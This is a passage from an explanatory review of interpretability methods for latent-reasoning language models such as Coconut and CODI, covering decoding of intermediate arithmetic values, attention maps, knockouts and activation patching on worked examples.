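| Thought 3 | end marker | |
| Thought 4 | symbol that precedes an answer | 5, 8 |
| Thought 5 | 40 | |
| Thought 6 | symbol that precedes an answer | 30 |
| Seventh vector | 70 | |

The crossword numbers, 3 and 10, appear just before their product, 30, and the sudoku numbers, 5 and 8, appear just before theirs, 40. The 30 appears again in thought 6, just before the total, 70. The loop never passes on the seventh vector, so its 70 only indicates what the last latent position had computed.

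To look for such patterns in over a thousand problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the answer:

1. Take a gold trace and link each result to the numbers that produced it, its operands.
2. Check that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. This always holds when the model is right.
3. Look for the operands of the final step among the top ten tokens of the latent vectors, starting from the last vector.
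4. If an operand is the result of an earlier step, look for that step's operands in earlier vectors still.
5. Count the trace as found if every number has a place.

In Carmen's problem, the search looks for 30 and 40, then for 10 and 3 before the 30 and for 5 and 8 before the 40. It ignores the operators because the models rarely encode them in a form that projection can detect, so finding 30, 40 and 70 in the right order doesn't confirm that the model added them.

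The GPT-2 version of Coconut had the most readable thoughts. The search found the original gold trace in 54% of the problems that the model answered correctly. Many problems have more than one valid solution, and accepting alternatives from a dataset of extra solutions raised the figure to 65%. It rose to 93% when the search could also take operands from the question, even if they didn't appear in any thought.

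This last allowance matters much more for the other three models. The search found a trace for 65% to 71% of their correct answers with it, but only 8% to 17% without it. These models usually encode intermediate results but not the numbers used to calculate them. In Carmen's problem, the search would find 30 and 40 in such a model's latent thoughts, but not 10, 3, 5 or 8.

As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave the search five traces from other problems with the same number of steps. It found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when it could use numbers from the question. So the top ten tokens are not so varied that the search can find any solution in them.

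This baseline is a weaker test of the 93% figure than of the 54% and 65%. The gold trace normally starts from numbers in the question, so those operands are already available, while a trace from another problem usually starts from different numbers. A fairer baseline for the looser search would combine the question's own numbers in wrong ways. The looser search is also easy to satisfy on short problems. A two-step solution has only one intermediate value, and the search found a trace in 99% of the two-step problems that the GPT-2 Coconut answered correctly. For five-step problems, which have four intermediate values, the rate was 38%. For CODI on GPT-2, the rate fell from 85% to 20%.

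Some of the search's failures on correct answers come from the method. In one problem, Rani, Monic and Bo have 46, 36 and 40 crabs, and the gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76 before adding 46. Coconut's thoughts contain 36, 46 and 40 but no 76, as if it added all three at once. In another problem, the gold trace writes 30% as 30/100, and the search fails because 100 doesn't appear in any thought. A third solution has 21 as an intermediate step, but the nearest tokens are 210 and 2100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. That seems fair for the strict search, but the looser one can also count a number that is in the top ten for another reason.

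When the model was wrong, the search still found a correct trace in 24% to 36% of cases. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must work out how much she had at the start. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The GPT-2 Coconut answers 140, apparently because it adds the 40 instead of subtracting it. Its thoughts contain the 40 and then a strong 140, while 60 ranks sixth at the answer position. An overseer searching for the correct solution would find it, even though the model had followed a different one.

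### Finding steps without the solution

When there is no gold trace to look for, Dilgren and Wiegreffe use a method called forward chaining. It treats the highest-ranked whole number in each thought as the result of a step, then tries every way of getting that result from two or three other numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Those numbers can come from the question, from earlier results or from the top ten tokens of a nearby earlier thought. The researchers test each proposed step three times. In each test, they change one number in the question, and the step passes if it correctly predicts the thought's new value.

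In one example problem, Ali has won 22 medals and his friend Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the model must find the total number given out. The solution is 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39, then 39 × 10 = 390. In the Llama version of CODI, thought 3 projects to 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The edits distinguish between these two calculations.

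| Edit to the question | Predicted by 5 + 22 − 10 | Predicted by 22 − 5 | Decoded from thought 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested 5 + 22 − 10 with the first three edits, and it passed only one of the three tests. They tested 22 − 5 with the first, second and fourth edits, and it passed all three. The method then verified 22 + 17 = 39 at thought 5, which passed all three tests, and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, which passed two of three. Working back from the answer, the method joined the three verified steps into a trace that matches the gold one.

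The edited runs also suggest that the decoded numbers follow the model's own calculation. When the 5 became a 6, the two friends should have had a total of 38 medals, but thought 5 projected to 40 and the model answered 400. The decoded value matched the model's mistake, which a reader who knew only the correct solution would not have predicted.

However, the numbers don't appear in the order the trace suggests. Thought 2 projects to 39, the friends' total, before thought 3 projects to 17, which the trace uses to calculate that total. The same happens in all four edited runs, where thought 2 has the same leading number as thought 5. Forward chaining found no step to explain the early 39 and skipped it, so the verified trace leaves it out. The model may have worked out the total while reading the question, or by a route that doesn't go through 17.

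Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied forward chaining to 460 of the 1,319 test problems, choosing those whose numbers were all different and took one token each. For the GPT-2 Coconut, the method found and verified a trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests. The rate fell to 84% when each step had to pass two tests and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% is probably too generous, because the wrong explanation of Ali's 17 would also have passed with a one-test requirement. The 67% may be too harsh, since a model can follow the proposed step and still miscalculate after an edit.

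Coconut's thoughts were much less readable on Llama than on GPT-2, with a rate of verified traces up to 49 percentage points lower. CODI's rate differed by no more than 8 points between the two. Coconut on Llama also lost only 5.8 points of accuracy when averages replaced its thoughts. It may do more of the arithmetic while processing the question, which would leave fewer steps to find in the thoughts.

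Wrong answers had fewer verified traces, by as much as 62 points for the GPT-2 Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a model skips steps when it is wrong, so a missing trace could warn of an error. The tests may add to the gap, because they require the model to carry out the same calculation correctly on edited versions of the question, and a model that struggles with the original is likely to struggle with those too. In that case, a missing trace could still be a useful warning, but it would not show the overseer what went wrong.

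The method also needs tasks in which each step combines known operators with numbers that fit in one token. At least one of those numbers must trace back to the question so that the researcher can change it. The method would be of almost no use on a logic puzzle in which every step results in "true" or "false". Like the backward search, it can't show that the model uses the trace.

### The same numbers in other kinds of model

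Aswal and colleagues compared how often such numbers appear in the arithmetic models from their removal experiments, including pause-as-thought, which has extra positions but no loop. They added two more controls, an ordinary pretrained model and one trained only to write out its steps. Neither had learned to use latent positions, so the researchers made both models run with them.

They projected the top vector at each of seven positions and counted a hit if the decoded tokens included any intermediate value from the gold trace. The table gives the hit rates for the GPT-2 models in percent.

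| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 | 70.1 | 41.5 |
| Coconut | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 45.4 |
| Pause-as-thought | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| Written steps only | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| Pretrained only | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

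Pause-as-thought has a higher overall hit rate than either continuous-thought model, so a model can have readable intermediate values at its extra positions without a latent loop. The overall rates exaggerate its lead over CODI, though, because almost all of CODI's hits come from four of the seven vectors. At each of those four, CODI's rate is about 9 to 12 points higher than pause-as-thought's.

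The alternation between numbers and non-numbers isn't specific to latent reasoning either. The GPT-2 model trained only to write out its steps also alternates at the same positions as CODI, though less sharply. Aswal and colleagues say the pattern could come from training on written solutions, from the way they set up the test or from something else. Training on written solutions seems a likely cause, in which case CODI's "placeholders" may be left over from the format of its training data. In those solutions, a closing bracket follows each result, and feeding back a vector that projects to "24" may have much the same effect as feeding in the token "24". In Walt's problem, thought 6 projects to that closing bracket.

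On Llama, CODI's strict alternation disappeared, and its overall hit rate was 30.2%. The ordinary pretrained Llama reached 30.7%, even though it solved only 7.7% of the problems, compared with 44.6% for CODI. Some of those hits may require no calculation. In the problem about John's grass, two of the intermediate values, 2 and 4, also appear in the question, so a model that simply repeated numbers from the question would score hits.

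Readable numbers were also a poor guide to accuracy. The Llama version of perturbed Coconut, whose training mixes examples from different stages, solved 51.7% of the problems with a hit rate of 9.0%, while standard Coconut solved 33.2% with a hit rate of 72.5%. Aswal and colleagues observed that later projections of standard Coconut's thoughts tend to repeat the same numbers, so its high hit rate overstates how much those thoughts contain.

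Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the thoughts follow the order of the solution, with the first vector matching the first step, the second vector the second step, and so on. In CODI on GPT-2, the match rate was 63.9% for the first vector, 15.3% for the third and 3.2% for the fifth. It was close to zero for the even-numbered vectors, which almost never contain a number. The rate fell steeply for later vectors in every trained model, which the researchers take as evidence that the thoughts are not an ordered scratchpad.

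This result rules out a scheme with one thought per step, but a looser order could still exist. In Walt's problem, the second result is in thought 3, so the test would count it as a miss even though the results appear in the right order. Most problems also have too few steps to match the later vectors, which would lower the rate whatever the model does. The backward search of Dilgren and Wiegreffe requires only that a result come after the numbers that produced it, and most correct answers met that condition. Even this looser order can fail, as in the problem about Ali's medals, where the total appeared before the difference.

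The controls of Aswal and colleagues therefore undermine the claim that decodable results reveal a mechanism special to Coconut or CODI, but they don't show that the decoded numbers are illusory. On GPT-2, the pretrained model had almost no hits and every model trained on worked solutions had many, so the numbers must come from that training. Pause-as-thought was trained this way too, and its accuracy on arithmetic falls when researchers remove its extra positions. It may well compute partial results at those positions without a loop, in which case its readable numbers would be as genuine as CODI's. The comparison also covers only hit rates. It is unknown whether pause-as-thought would pass the stricter test of forward chaining, in which a number must change correctly with the question.

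### Tuned lenses

Vocabulary projection works best on the top layer, because lower layers represent information in a form that the output layer may not decode correctly. A tuned lens is meant to correct for this by using a small trained translator at each layer to convert that layer's vectors into a form the output layer can decode. In 2026, a few small, informal experiments applied tuned lenses to the Llama version of CODI, with translators trained on only 500 arithmetic problems.

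One experiment asked for the final size of a team that starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, after which each member recruits another 2. The answer is 24, since 8 members recruit 16 more. Plain projection decoded the correct intermediate values, 8 and 16. A lens trained on ordinary text also decoded 10, which the experimenter took as evidence that the thoughts already contained the final answer. Since 10 is incorrect, it might be the model's own wrong answer, from adding 2 to 8, or a product of the lens.

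Translators trained directly on latent thoughts did worse than those trained on text. They mostly reproduced the top layer's output and failed on vectors from ordinary text, which suggests that they overfitted. The result fits the idea that CODI's thoughts stay fairly close to the vectors it uses for words, but the evidence is weak because there was so little training data.

In the same experiments, answers were easiest to detect in every other thought, whether the test used only the top token or the top ten. The experimenter interpreted this as CODI storing a number in one thought and computing with it in the next. None of these experiments included a model that only writes out its steps. Such a model shows the same alternation, at least on GPT-2, so the pattern alone can't establish that CODI switches between storing and computing.

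## What attention maps show about where latent reasoning happens

Vocabulary projection reads one vector at a time, so it can find 24 in one thought and 28 in another, but it can't show whether the model used the 24 to calculate the 28. Researchers often check this with attention, because attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. If the position that produces 28 attends strongly to the positions that hold 4 and 24, it is more plausible that the model added them.

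### How a head divides its weight

At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query *q* determines what the position gathers, the key *k* determines how strongly other positions' queries match it, and the value *v* is what the head passes on. The weights and output at position *t* are

$$\alpha_{t\to j}=\frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{\,q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t\to j}\,v_j.$$

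The fraction is a softmax, and *d* is the number of entries in each query and key. Dividing the scores by the square root of *d* keeps them from growing with the size of the model.

An attention map is a grid of these weights for one head. Each row is a position that receives information, and each column is a position the information can come from. In a continuous-thought model, the rows and columns cover the question, the begin-thought marker, the latent positions, the end-thought marker and the answer. A bright cell in the answer's row and latent position 3's column means the head gave latent position 3 a lot of weight when the model was producing its answer.

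A column's contents depend on the layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Equally bright cells in the bottom layer and the tenth can therefore represent very different information.

The map also leaves out the value vectors that the weights multiply. Suppose a head at the answer position attends to three earlier positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 3, the three contributions have lengths of about 0.07, 0.48 and 0.27, so the position with the largest weight contributes least.

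Attention heads in many language models put much of their weight on the first token of the text, almost regardless of what it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is often very small.

Averaging attention maps can also hide what individual heads do. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps per problem, and researchers often average them. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its weight on "4" and 0.1 on the first word, while another puts 0.9 on "6" and 0.1 on the first word. The average is 0.45 on each number and 0.1 on the first word. Two heads that each split their weight that way would give the same average, so it can't show whether any head attended to both numbers.

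An average also dilutes specialised heads. In GPT-2 Small, a head that put 0.9 of its weight on "41" would add only about 0.006 to the average, even if the answer depended entirely on that head.

### Operands among CODI's most attended tokens

Shen and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each of CODI's latent positions attended to most. They don't explain in their paper how they combined the attention heads. According to a small, informal replication in 2026, one of the researchers said that they averaged the weights over every head in every layer.

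One of Shen and colleagues' examples is the problem about Walt's walks, which has the steps 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28 and 41 − 28 = 13. For each position, they print seven to nine of the most attended tokens. The table below includes only the tokens that are numbers from the question or earlier positions that had produced a number.

| Position | Produces | Decodes to | Question numbers attended | Earlier results attended |
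|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin-thought marker | thought 1 | 24 | 4, 6, 41 | |
| Latent position 1 | thought 2 | punctuation | 41 | 24 |
| Latent position 2 | thought 3 | 28 | 4, 6, 41 | 24 |
| Latent position 3 | thought 4 | punctuation | 41 | 24, 28 |
| Latent position 4 | thought 5 | 28 | 4 | 24, 28 |
| Latent position 5 | thought 6 | punctuation | | 28 |
| Latent position 6 | seventh vector | 28 | 4 | 24, 28 |
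| Colon before the answer | answer | 13 | 41 | 28 |

At each step of the solution, the position that produces the result attends to the operands. The begin-thought marker attends to 4 and 6 and produces 24. Latent position 2 attends to 4 and to the marker that produced 24, and produces 28. The colon attends to 41 and to a position that produced 28, and produces the answer, 13.

Some of these matches could easily occur by chance. The question contains only three numbers, and the lists for the begin-thought marker and latent position 2 include all of them. Finding 4 and 6 on the marker's list is therefore weak evidence that the model multiplied them and left out 41. The colon's list is more informative because the printed part includes 41 but not 4 or 6. The question's first word, "On", has no bearing on the arithmetic but comes first in all eight lists, probably because it is an attention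 sink.

In another example, Shen and colleagues report that latent position 2 attends to a 1 and a 7 and produces a 7. That fits 1 × 7 = 7, but it also fits an attention head that copies the 7. They acknowledge that attention doesn't show the operator, and infer that the model's layers carry out the multiplication implicitly. This is reasonable, since a head only adds up weighted values and a separate part of each layer can then transform the sum, but the evidence for multiplication comes from the correct solution rather than the attention map.

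The informal replication produced similar lists for CODI on GPT-2. It also found that when an operand is in the question, the attention weight sometimes falls on an unrelated token just after the number. In Walt's problem, for example, the word "as" follows "6 times" and appears on several of the lists. The model could still be using the operand in these cases, because the later token may already carry information about the number from a lower layer. But counting nearby tokens as matches, as well as the operands themselves, makes chance matches more likely.

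The replication also found meaningful averaged attention patterns in CODI's written mode, where the model attends to numbers spelled out in the solution, so the pattern is not distinctive of latent reasoning. CODI uses the same weights in both modes and may use some of the same heads to collect operands from text and from latent positions. The experimenters also doubted that the pattern would hold in larger models or on harder tasks, and argued that the match between attended tokens and operands must be specific to simple arithmetic. An arithmetic step has two or three inputs, each usually a single token, while the premises of something like a legal argument would be spread over whole sentences.

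### Which steps store and which compute

*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) goes further and concludes from CODI's alternation between numbers and punctuation that even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate. The paper bases this on attention maps, again averaged over heads and layers, together with probes and interventions. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the storing steps, and when the model was forced to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the calculating steps.

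Other experiments seem to contradict this only because their numbering differs. In Walt's problem, the readable numbers are in odd-numbered vectors, namely thoughts 1, 3 and 5 and the seventh vector. Shen and colleagues label the latent positions instead, so the same numbers come out at the begin-thought marker and at even positions 2, 4 and 6.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied three-step problems and found the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of six latent vectors, which are probably thoughts 3 and 5. *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, which reports the informal tuned-lens experiments on the same Llama model, found intermediate values most often at steps 2 and 4. It counts from 0, starting with the vector from before the latent positions, so these are probably thoughts 3 and 5 as well.

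These results can therefore all describe the same thoughts. *Scratchpad Thinking* also fits if its step numbers start at zero or follow Shen and colleagues' position labels, because its even-numbered storing steps are then the thoughts with readable numbers. If thought 1 is step 1, its storing steps are instead the thoughts that project to punctuation.

The two informal projects both treat the paper as support, but they interpret it in opposite ways. *Latent reasoning sprint 1* says that a step with a readable number stores that number and the next step computes with it. According to the replication, such a step has just computed the number, and the next step stores it.

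The latent loop makes these interpretations easier to reconcile. In Walt's problem, the model computes the 24 at the begin-thought marker and passes it from the top layer there to the bottom layer at latent position 1. The 24 is therefore available at latent position 1 from the bottom layer up, even though that position's output decodes to punctuation. A head in a low layer can read it there, but probably not at the marker, where the model hasn't computed it by that layer.

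The attention patterns fit this account. In the replication, positions that produced no readable number attended most to the position just before them. Later calculations attended to these positions without readable numbers rather than to the ones that had produced the numbers. In Walt's problem, latent position 1 is on every later latent position's list of most-attended positions, and it ranks above the begin-thought marker wherever both appear.

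Ordinary text works the same way. A model computes the token "24" at the position before it, then reads it from the token's own position. Any model that feeds its outputs back in therefore alternates to some extent between computing and storing. This does not explain why latent position 1 in CODI, which has the 24 from the start, produces punctuation instead of going straight on to 28. The format of the written solutions may be the cause, since the GPT-2 model that Aswal and colleagues trained only on written steps shows a similar but not identical alternation.

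None of this shows that the model computes anything important at the positions that produce punctuation. *Latent reasoning sprint 1* offers one argument that it does. The decoded probabilities were most spread out at steps 3 and 5, apart from step 1, and the experimenter took this as a sign of active computation. But a thought that doesn't resemble any one token would also have spread-out probabilities. The experimenter also linked this result to the large drop in accuracy when Cywinski and colleagues overrode latents 3 and 5. If the numbering above is right, those latents are steps 2 and 4 in the experimenter's count, where the readable numbers are, so the two results concern different thoughts.

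### Two routes to the answer

Averaged attention maps of a 144-head model can't show which heads bring which numbers to the answer. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) made this easier to study by training CODI on a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer. They examined individual heads and averaged only over examples.

Their task replaces word problems with a chain of calculations. The model receives a list of whole numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on, each between 1 and 49, and has to compute

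$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}\,x_t+1 \pmod{50}.$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first value is 6. The second is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the third, which is the answer, is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The model must calculate only one intermediate value, 5. Each value depends on the one before it, and every correct value is known and fits in one token, which is rarely true of word problems.

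As in the original CODI, the model learns to solve the task both with written steps and with six latent thoughts. Training aligns the two modes at an answer marker, the last token before the answer. In the written mode, this marker falls between the 5 and the answer, 21.

On lists of three inputs, several heads put a lot of weight on the last input at both the end-thought marker and the answer marker. Liang and Pan give as examples both heads in layers 1 and 2 and one head in layer 3. In the example above, these heads would bring the 4 straight from the question to the position where the model produces 21.

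The 5 seems to take another route. Liang and Pan trained probes to predict each value from the model's hidden vectors, using only problems the model had solved. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The intermediate value became readable at the begin-thought marker after the second layer, and the probes predicted it correctly almost every time at all six latent positions. Vocabulary projection gave a consistent result, with the correct intermediate value receiving an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across those positions. The probes could barely predict the last input at the latent positions, but they were almost always right at the end-thought marker and right about 85% of the time at the answer marker.

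These measurements show where each value can be found, but not where the answer marker gets it. To test where it does, Liang and Pan used attention knockouts. In every head and layer, they set the answer marker's scores for chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax. This gave those positions zero weight, and each head divided its weight among the rest.

They first blocked the begin-thought marker, all six latent positions and the end-thought marker at once. They then reopened one of these positions at a time. The table gives accuracy on problems that the intact model had solved.

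| Only position left open | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Begin-thought marker | 4.9 |
| Latent position 1 | 87 |
| Latent position 2 | 97 |
| Latent position 3 | 94 |
| Latent position 4 | 80 |
| Latent position 5 | 47 |
| Latent position 6 | 28 |
| End-thought marker | 4 |

An accuracy of 3.8% is no better than guessing from the last input alone. Some last inputs leave few possible answers; if the last input is 25, for example, the answer can only be 1 or 26. If the intermediate values were equally common, always making the best guess from the last input would give an accuracy of about 6%. With these positions blocked, the answer marker can still attend to all three inputs, but it apparently can't compute the 5 itself and then finish the problem.

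Reopening individual positions helps rule out another explanation, that the model fails simply because blocking so many positions disrupts its attention. When the answer marker could attend to latent position 2 but not to the other seven positions, the model was almost as accurate as before. When the answer marker could attend only to the begin-thought marker, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing. The model's accuracy therefore depends on something specific to the latent positions, especially the first four.

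The same result supports the direct route for the last input, the 4. Because the model can't attend to later positions, information about the 4 can exist only at its own position and those after it. With everything else after the question blocked, the answer marker can get the 4 only from the 4's position in the question or from latent position 2. The probes could barely find the 4 at the latent positions, so the answer marker almost certainly gets it straight from the question.

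The two routes merge at the answer marker. In the example, the latent positions supply the 5, the question supplies the 4, and the model combines them into 21. Liang and Pan's experiments copying vectors between runs supported this account. The answer marker also attended directly to the last input on longer lists.

The table also shows that the model can't always use a readable value to answer. The probes found the intermediate value almost every time at latent position 6, but accuracy was 28% when only that position was left open. With only the begin-thought marker open, accuracy was just 4.9%, although the value was already readable there after the second layer. The likely reason is the delay between computing and storing seen in CODI's word problems. The answer marker can read the value from the begin-thought marker only in the third layer, which is the last. The value then enters latent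 position 1 as input to the first layer, so the answer marker can read it there in any layer.

Walt's problem shows a similar pair of routes. At the colon, CODI attends to 41 in the question and to a latent position that produced 28. Training may encourage this arrangement in both models, because the written mode has to do the last step just before the answer, at the position where training aligns the two modes. The two routes may therefore be specific to CODI's method. The evidence from Walt's problem is also much weaker than the evidence from the small model, because it doesn't include a knockout.

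### From attending to reasoning

Suppose a researcher sees that the colon attends to 41 and to a position that produced 28, and concludes that CODI subtracted one from the other. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Some of the model's heads attend to both places when it produces the answer, and the pattern isn't a product of averaging.
2. The value vectors there are large enough to matter.
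3. What the heads carry away is the 41 and the 28, and not other information stored at the same positions.
4. The answer depends on that information.
5. The model subtracts one number from the other, and doesn't use them in another way.

An attention map can support the idea that a head attends to the 41. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would show whether the 41's contribution is large. Neither the map nor this product shows what information the contribution contains or what later layers do with it.

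Researchers had already debated whether attention explains the predictions of older language models. In *Attention Is Not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered to a prediction. They could also often rearrange the weights, or construct very different ones, and get almost the same prediction. They argued that attention can't explain a model's answer if the model would have given the same answer while attending to other words.

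Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that this shows less than it seems to. A prediction can have several explanations, and finding a second doesn't make the first false. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new attention weights separately for each example without changing the rest of the network, so there may be no trained model that would produce those weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, alternatives were harder to find. They also gave the original and altered weights to a simpler network, which generally did better with the original ones, so those weights contained useful information.

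They suggested first checking whether a task needs attention at all, by giving every word the same weight. On some datasets this hardly lowered accuracy, so the learned weights could explain little of it. The removal tests are a close equivalent for latent reasoning. Coconut answers ProsQA puzzles almost as well without its latent thoughts, so even an orderly attention map over its latent positions can't explain much of its accuracy there.

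The debate doesn't apply directly to Coconut or CODI, whose many layers of heads make a single attention map even less informative. But it distinguishes the claim that attention reliably shows where a model gathers information from the claim that the model could have reached its answer only that way. The first can be true even if the second is false.

Aswal and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace and apply the same caution to latent reasoning, asking for matched controls and causal tests. They describe the existing evidence for CODI's scratchpad as largely observational and limited to one kind of task. Their controls compared decoded numbers rather than attention maps, and so don't show that the maps would look the same without a latent loop. Similar patterns in CODI's written mode make that more likely, at least for the averaged maps.

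A knockout tests whether the answer depends on a path, which an attention map can't establish. Liang and Pan's knockouts show that the answer marker in their small model depends on information from the latent positions. But a knockout doesn't identify what that information is. Latent position 2 might supply the 5, or the product 54, from which the model could still work out the 5. The 5 is more likely because probes can read it directly at that position.

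A knockout also doesn't show where the model computed the value. Liang and Pan restricted only what the answer marker could attend to, so the latent positions could still attend to the question and one another. Latent position 4 may support 80% accuracy because the model computed the 5 there or because it copied the 5 from an earlier position.

Redundant paths also make blocking experiments hard to interpret. Any one of the first four latent positions is enough for at least 80% accuracy, so blocking just one would probably change little. A researcher who tried only that might conclude that the position had no role, even though the answer marker normally attends to it along with the others. Blocking all four avoids this mistake, but it makes the heads distribute attention in ways that never occurred in training. Aswal and colleagues add that even causal tests can be compatible with more than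 one explanation.

To show that the latent positions supply the intermediate value itself, the researcher has to make a more specific change, such as replacing the 5 with a 7 while leaving the last input at 4, and check whether the answer changes from 21 to 29.

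## Changing latent thoughts to find where the computation is done

To change an intermediate value in a model from 5 to 7, a researcher can replace the vector that represents it with one from a run on another problem where the value is already 7. This is easier than editing the vector directly, because no entry is labelled with the number the vector represents. The method, called activation patching, tests whether a vector affects the answer. Repeating it across positions and layers narrows down where the model does the computation.

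### Copying a vector from one run to another

Liang and Pan used patching on their three-layer CODI model, which multiplies a running value by each new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is 5 and the answer is 21. A patch takes four steps:

1. Run the model on these inputs and save its internal vectors. This is the clean run, and it gives 21.
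2. Change one input and run the model again. Liang and Pan double the input, so the 9 becomes 18. The intermediate value is now 6 × 18 + 1 = 109, which leaves 9, and the answer is 9 × 4 + 1 = 37. This is the altered run.
3. Repeat the altered run, but at one position and layer replace the vector with the saved one from the clean run. The model recomputes everything that depends on it.
4. Check whether the answer goes back from 37 to 21.

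Over many problems, the result is a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{patched}}-A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{altered}}}.$$

Each *A* is the share of problems on which that kind of run gives the same answer as the clean run. If the altered runs give that answer 4% of the time by coincidence, the patched runs 52% and the clean runs 100%, the recovery is (52 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 50%.

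Vocabulary projection and attention maps do not change the run, whereas patching inserts a vector into it. The patched run has the same inputs and weights as the altered run, so if the answer changes, the inserted vector must have caused the change.

Researchers also patch in the opposite direction. Copying a clean vector into an altered run tests whether it can restore the original answer while the rest of the model processes the altered problem. To test whether the model relied on a vector in the clean run, researchers replace it with one from another run. If they know which number the new vector represents, they can also check whether the answer changes to match.

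### Swapping the 8 and the 16

Researchers applied the second kind of patch to CODI on the one-billion-parameter Llama, with the three-step problems whose intermediate values decode at thoughts 3 and 5. They wrote 20 templates and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. One template is the team problem, in which 3 members recruit 5 more and each member then recruits another 2. Its steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

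Thought 3 projects to 8 and thought 5 to 16. Over 1,000 problems, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at these thoughts even when the model's answer was wrong. Finding the right values was therefore weak evidence that the model would use them correctly.

The researchers then replaced one thought at a time with an average taken from other problems. At thoughts 3 and 5, accuracy fell notably if those problems had different intermediate values, but did not change if they had the same one. Neither kind of average reduced accuracy at the other thoughts, and after thought 5 even random vectors made no difference.

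Same-value averages blur most of what is particular to a problem. The average for 8 keeps the 8, but not whether it came from 3 + 5 or 2 + 6. If the model answers just as well with the average, its answer probably depends on little in thought 3 beyond the 8.

The patches at the other thoughts are harmless, which shows that the vector entering latent position 4 is interchangeable between problems. The position itself may still do important work, because thought 5, which holds the 16, comes out of the top of latent position 4. The model can calculate the 16 there by attending to earlier positions, whatever generic vector it starts from.

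A drop in accuracy could also mean that a foreign vector disrupts the model's computation. To rule this out, the researchers predicted the new answer. Suppose they replace the 16 in thought 5 with a vector for 20. The last step adds the 8 existing members to the people they recruit, so the answer should change from 24 to 8 + 20 = 28. If the vector only disrupted the computation, the model might give any wrong number, and there would be no particular reason for it to be 28.

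Thought 5 suits this test better than thought 3, because the solution uses the 8 twice. If a patch changed the 8 to a 9, the model might use the 9 in both steps and answer 27. Or it might use the 9 only for the multiplication, take the 8 from elsewhere for the addition, and answer 26.

The model almost never gave the predicted answer without a patch. It gave that answer much more often when the researchers replaced the thought with the average than when they replaced it with a random vector or left it unchanged. This held whether the average came from the same template or from other templates, and also when they replaced the residual stream at every layer of that position along with the thought. Because averages from other templates worked too, the results suggest that the model represents 20 in much the same way whether the problem is about recruiting people or something else.

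Most answers still didn't follow the patch. The researchers describe the change as subtle, because they altered only one vector and the question still pointed to 24. They also found signs that the model partly works out the intermediate values, and even the final answer, while it reads the question. The patched 20 would then conflict with a 16 or a 24 that the model had computed separately.

Their last experiment removed that competition by taking the specific numbers out of the question. For each template, they averaged the model's internal vectors over 50 versions with different numbers, which kept the problem's structure but obscured the 3, the 5 and the 2. With this averaged prompt, the model almost never answered correctly. Putting the original thoughts back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with a baseline of 55%. Averages from other problems with the same intermediate values worked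 just as well, while averages with the wrong values did not raise accuracy.

The intermediate values are therefore enough for a correct answer in some cases, and seem to be the main thing the thoughts contribute. The shortfall may arise because the model normally gets much of its accuracy from numbers in the question. For example, the last step of the problem about Walt's walks needs the 41 from the question, which averaging would blur. But an averaged prompt is also unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of the shortfall may come from the experiment itself.

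### A value that stays readable after a patch stops working

In the three-layer model, probes read the correct intermediate value almost every time at all six latent positions. But readability is a poor guide to influence, because recovery after a change to the second input ranges from 100% to zero depending on which position is patched. The table compares these recovery rates with the knockout experiment, in which Liang and Pan left the answer marker only one source of information after the question.

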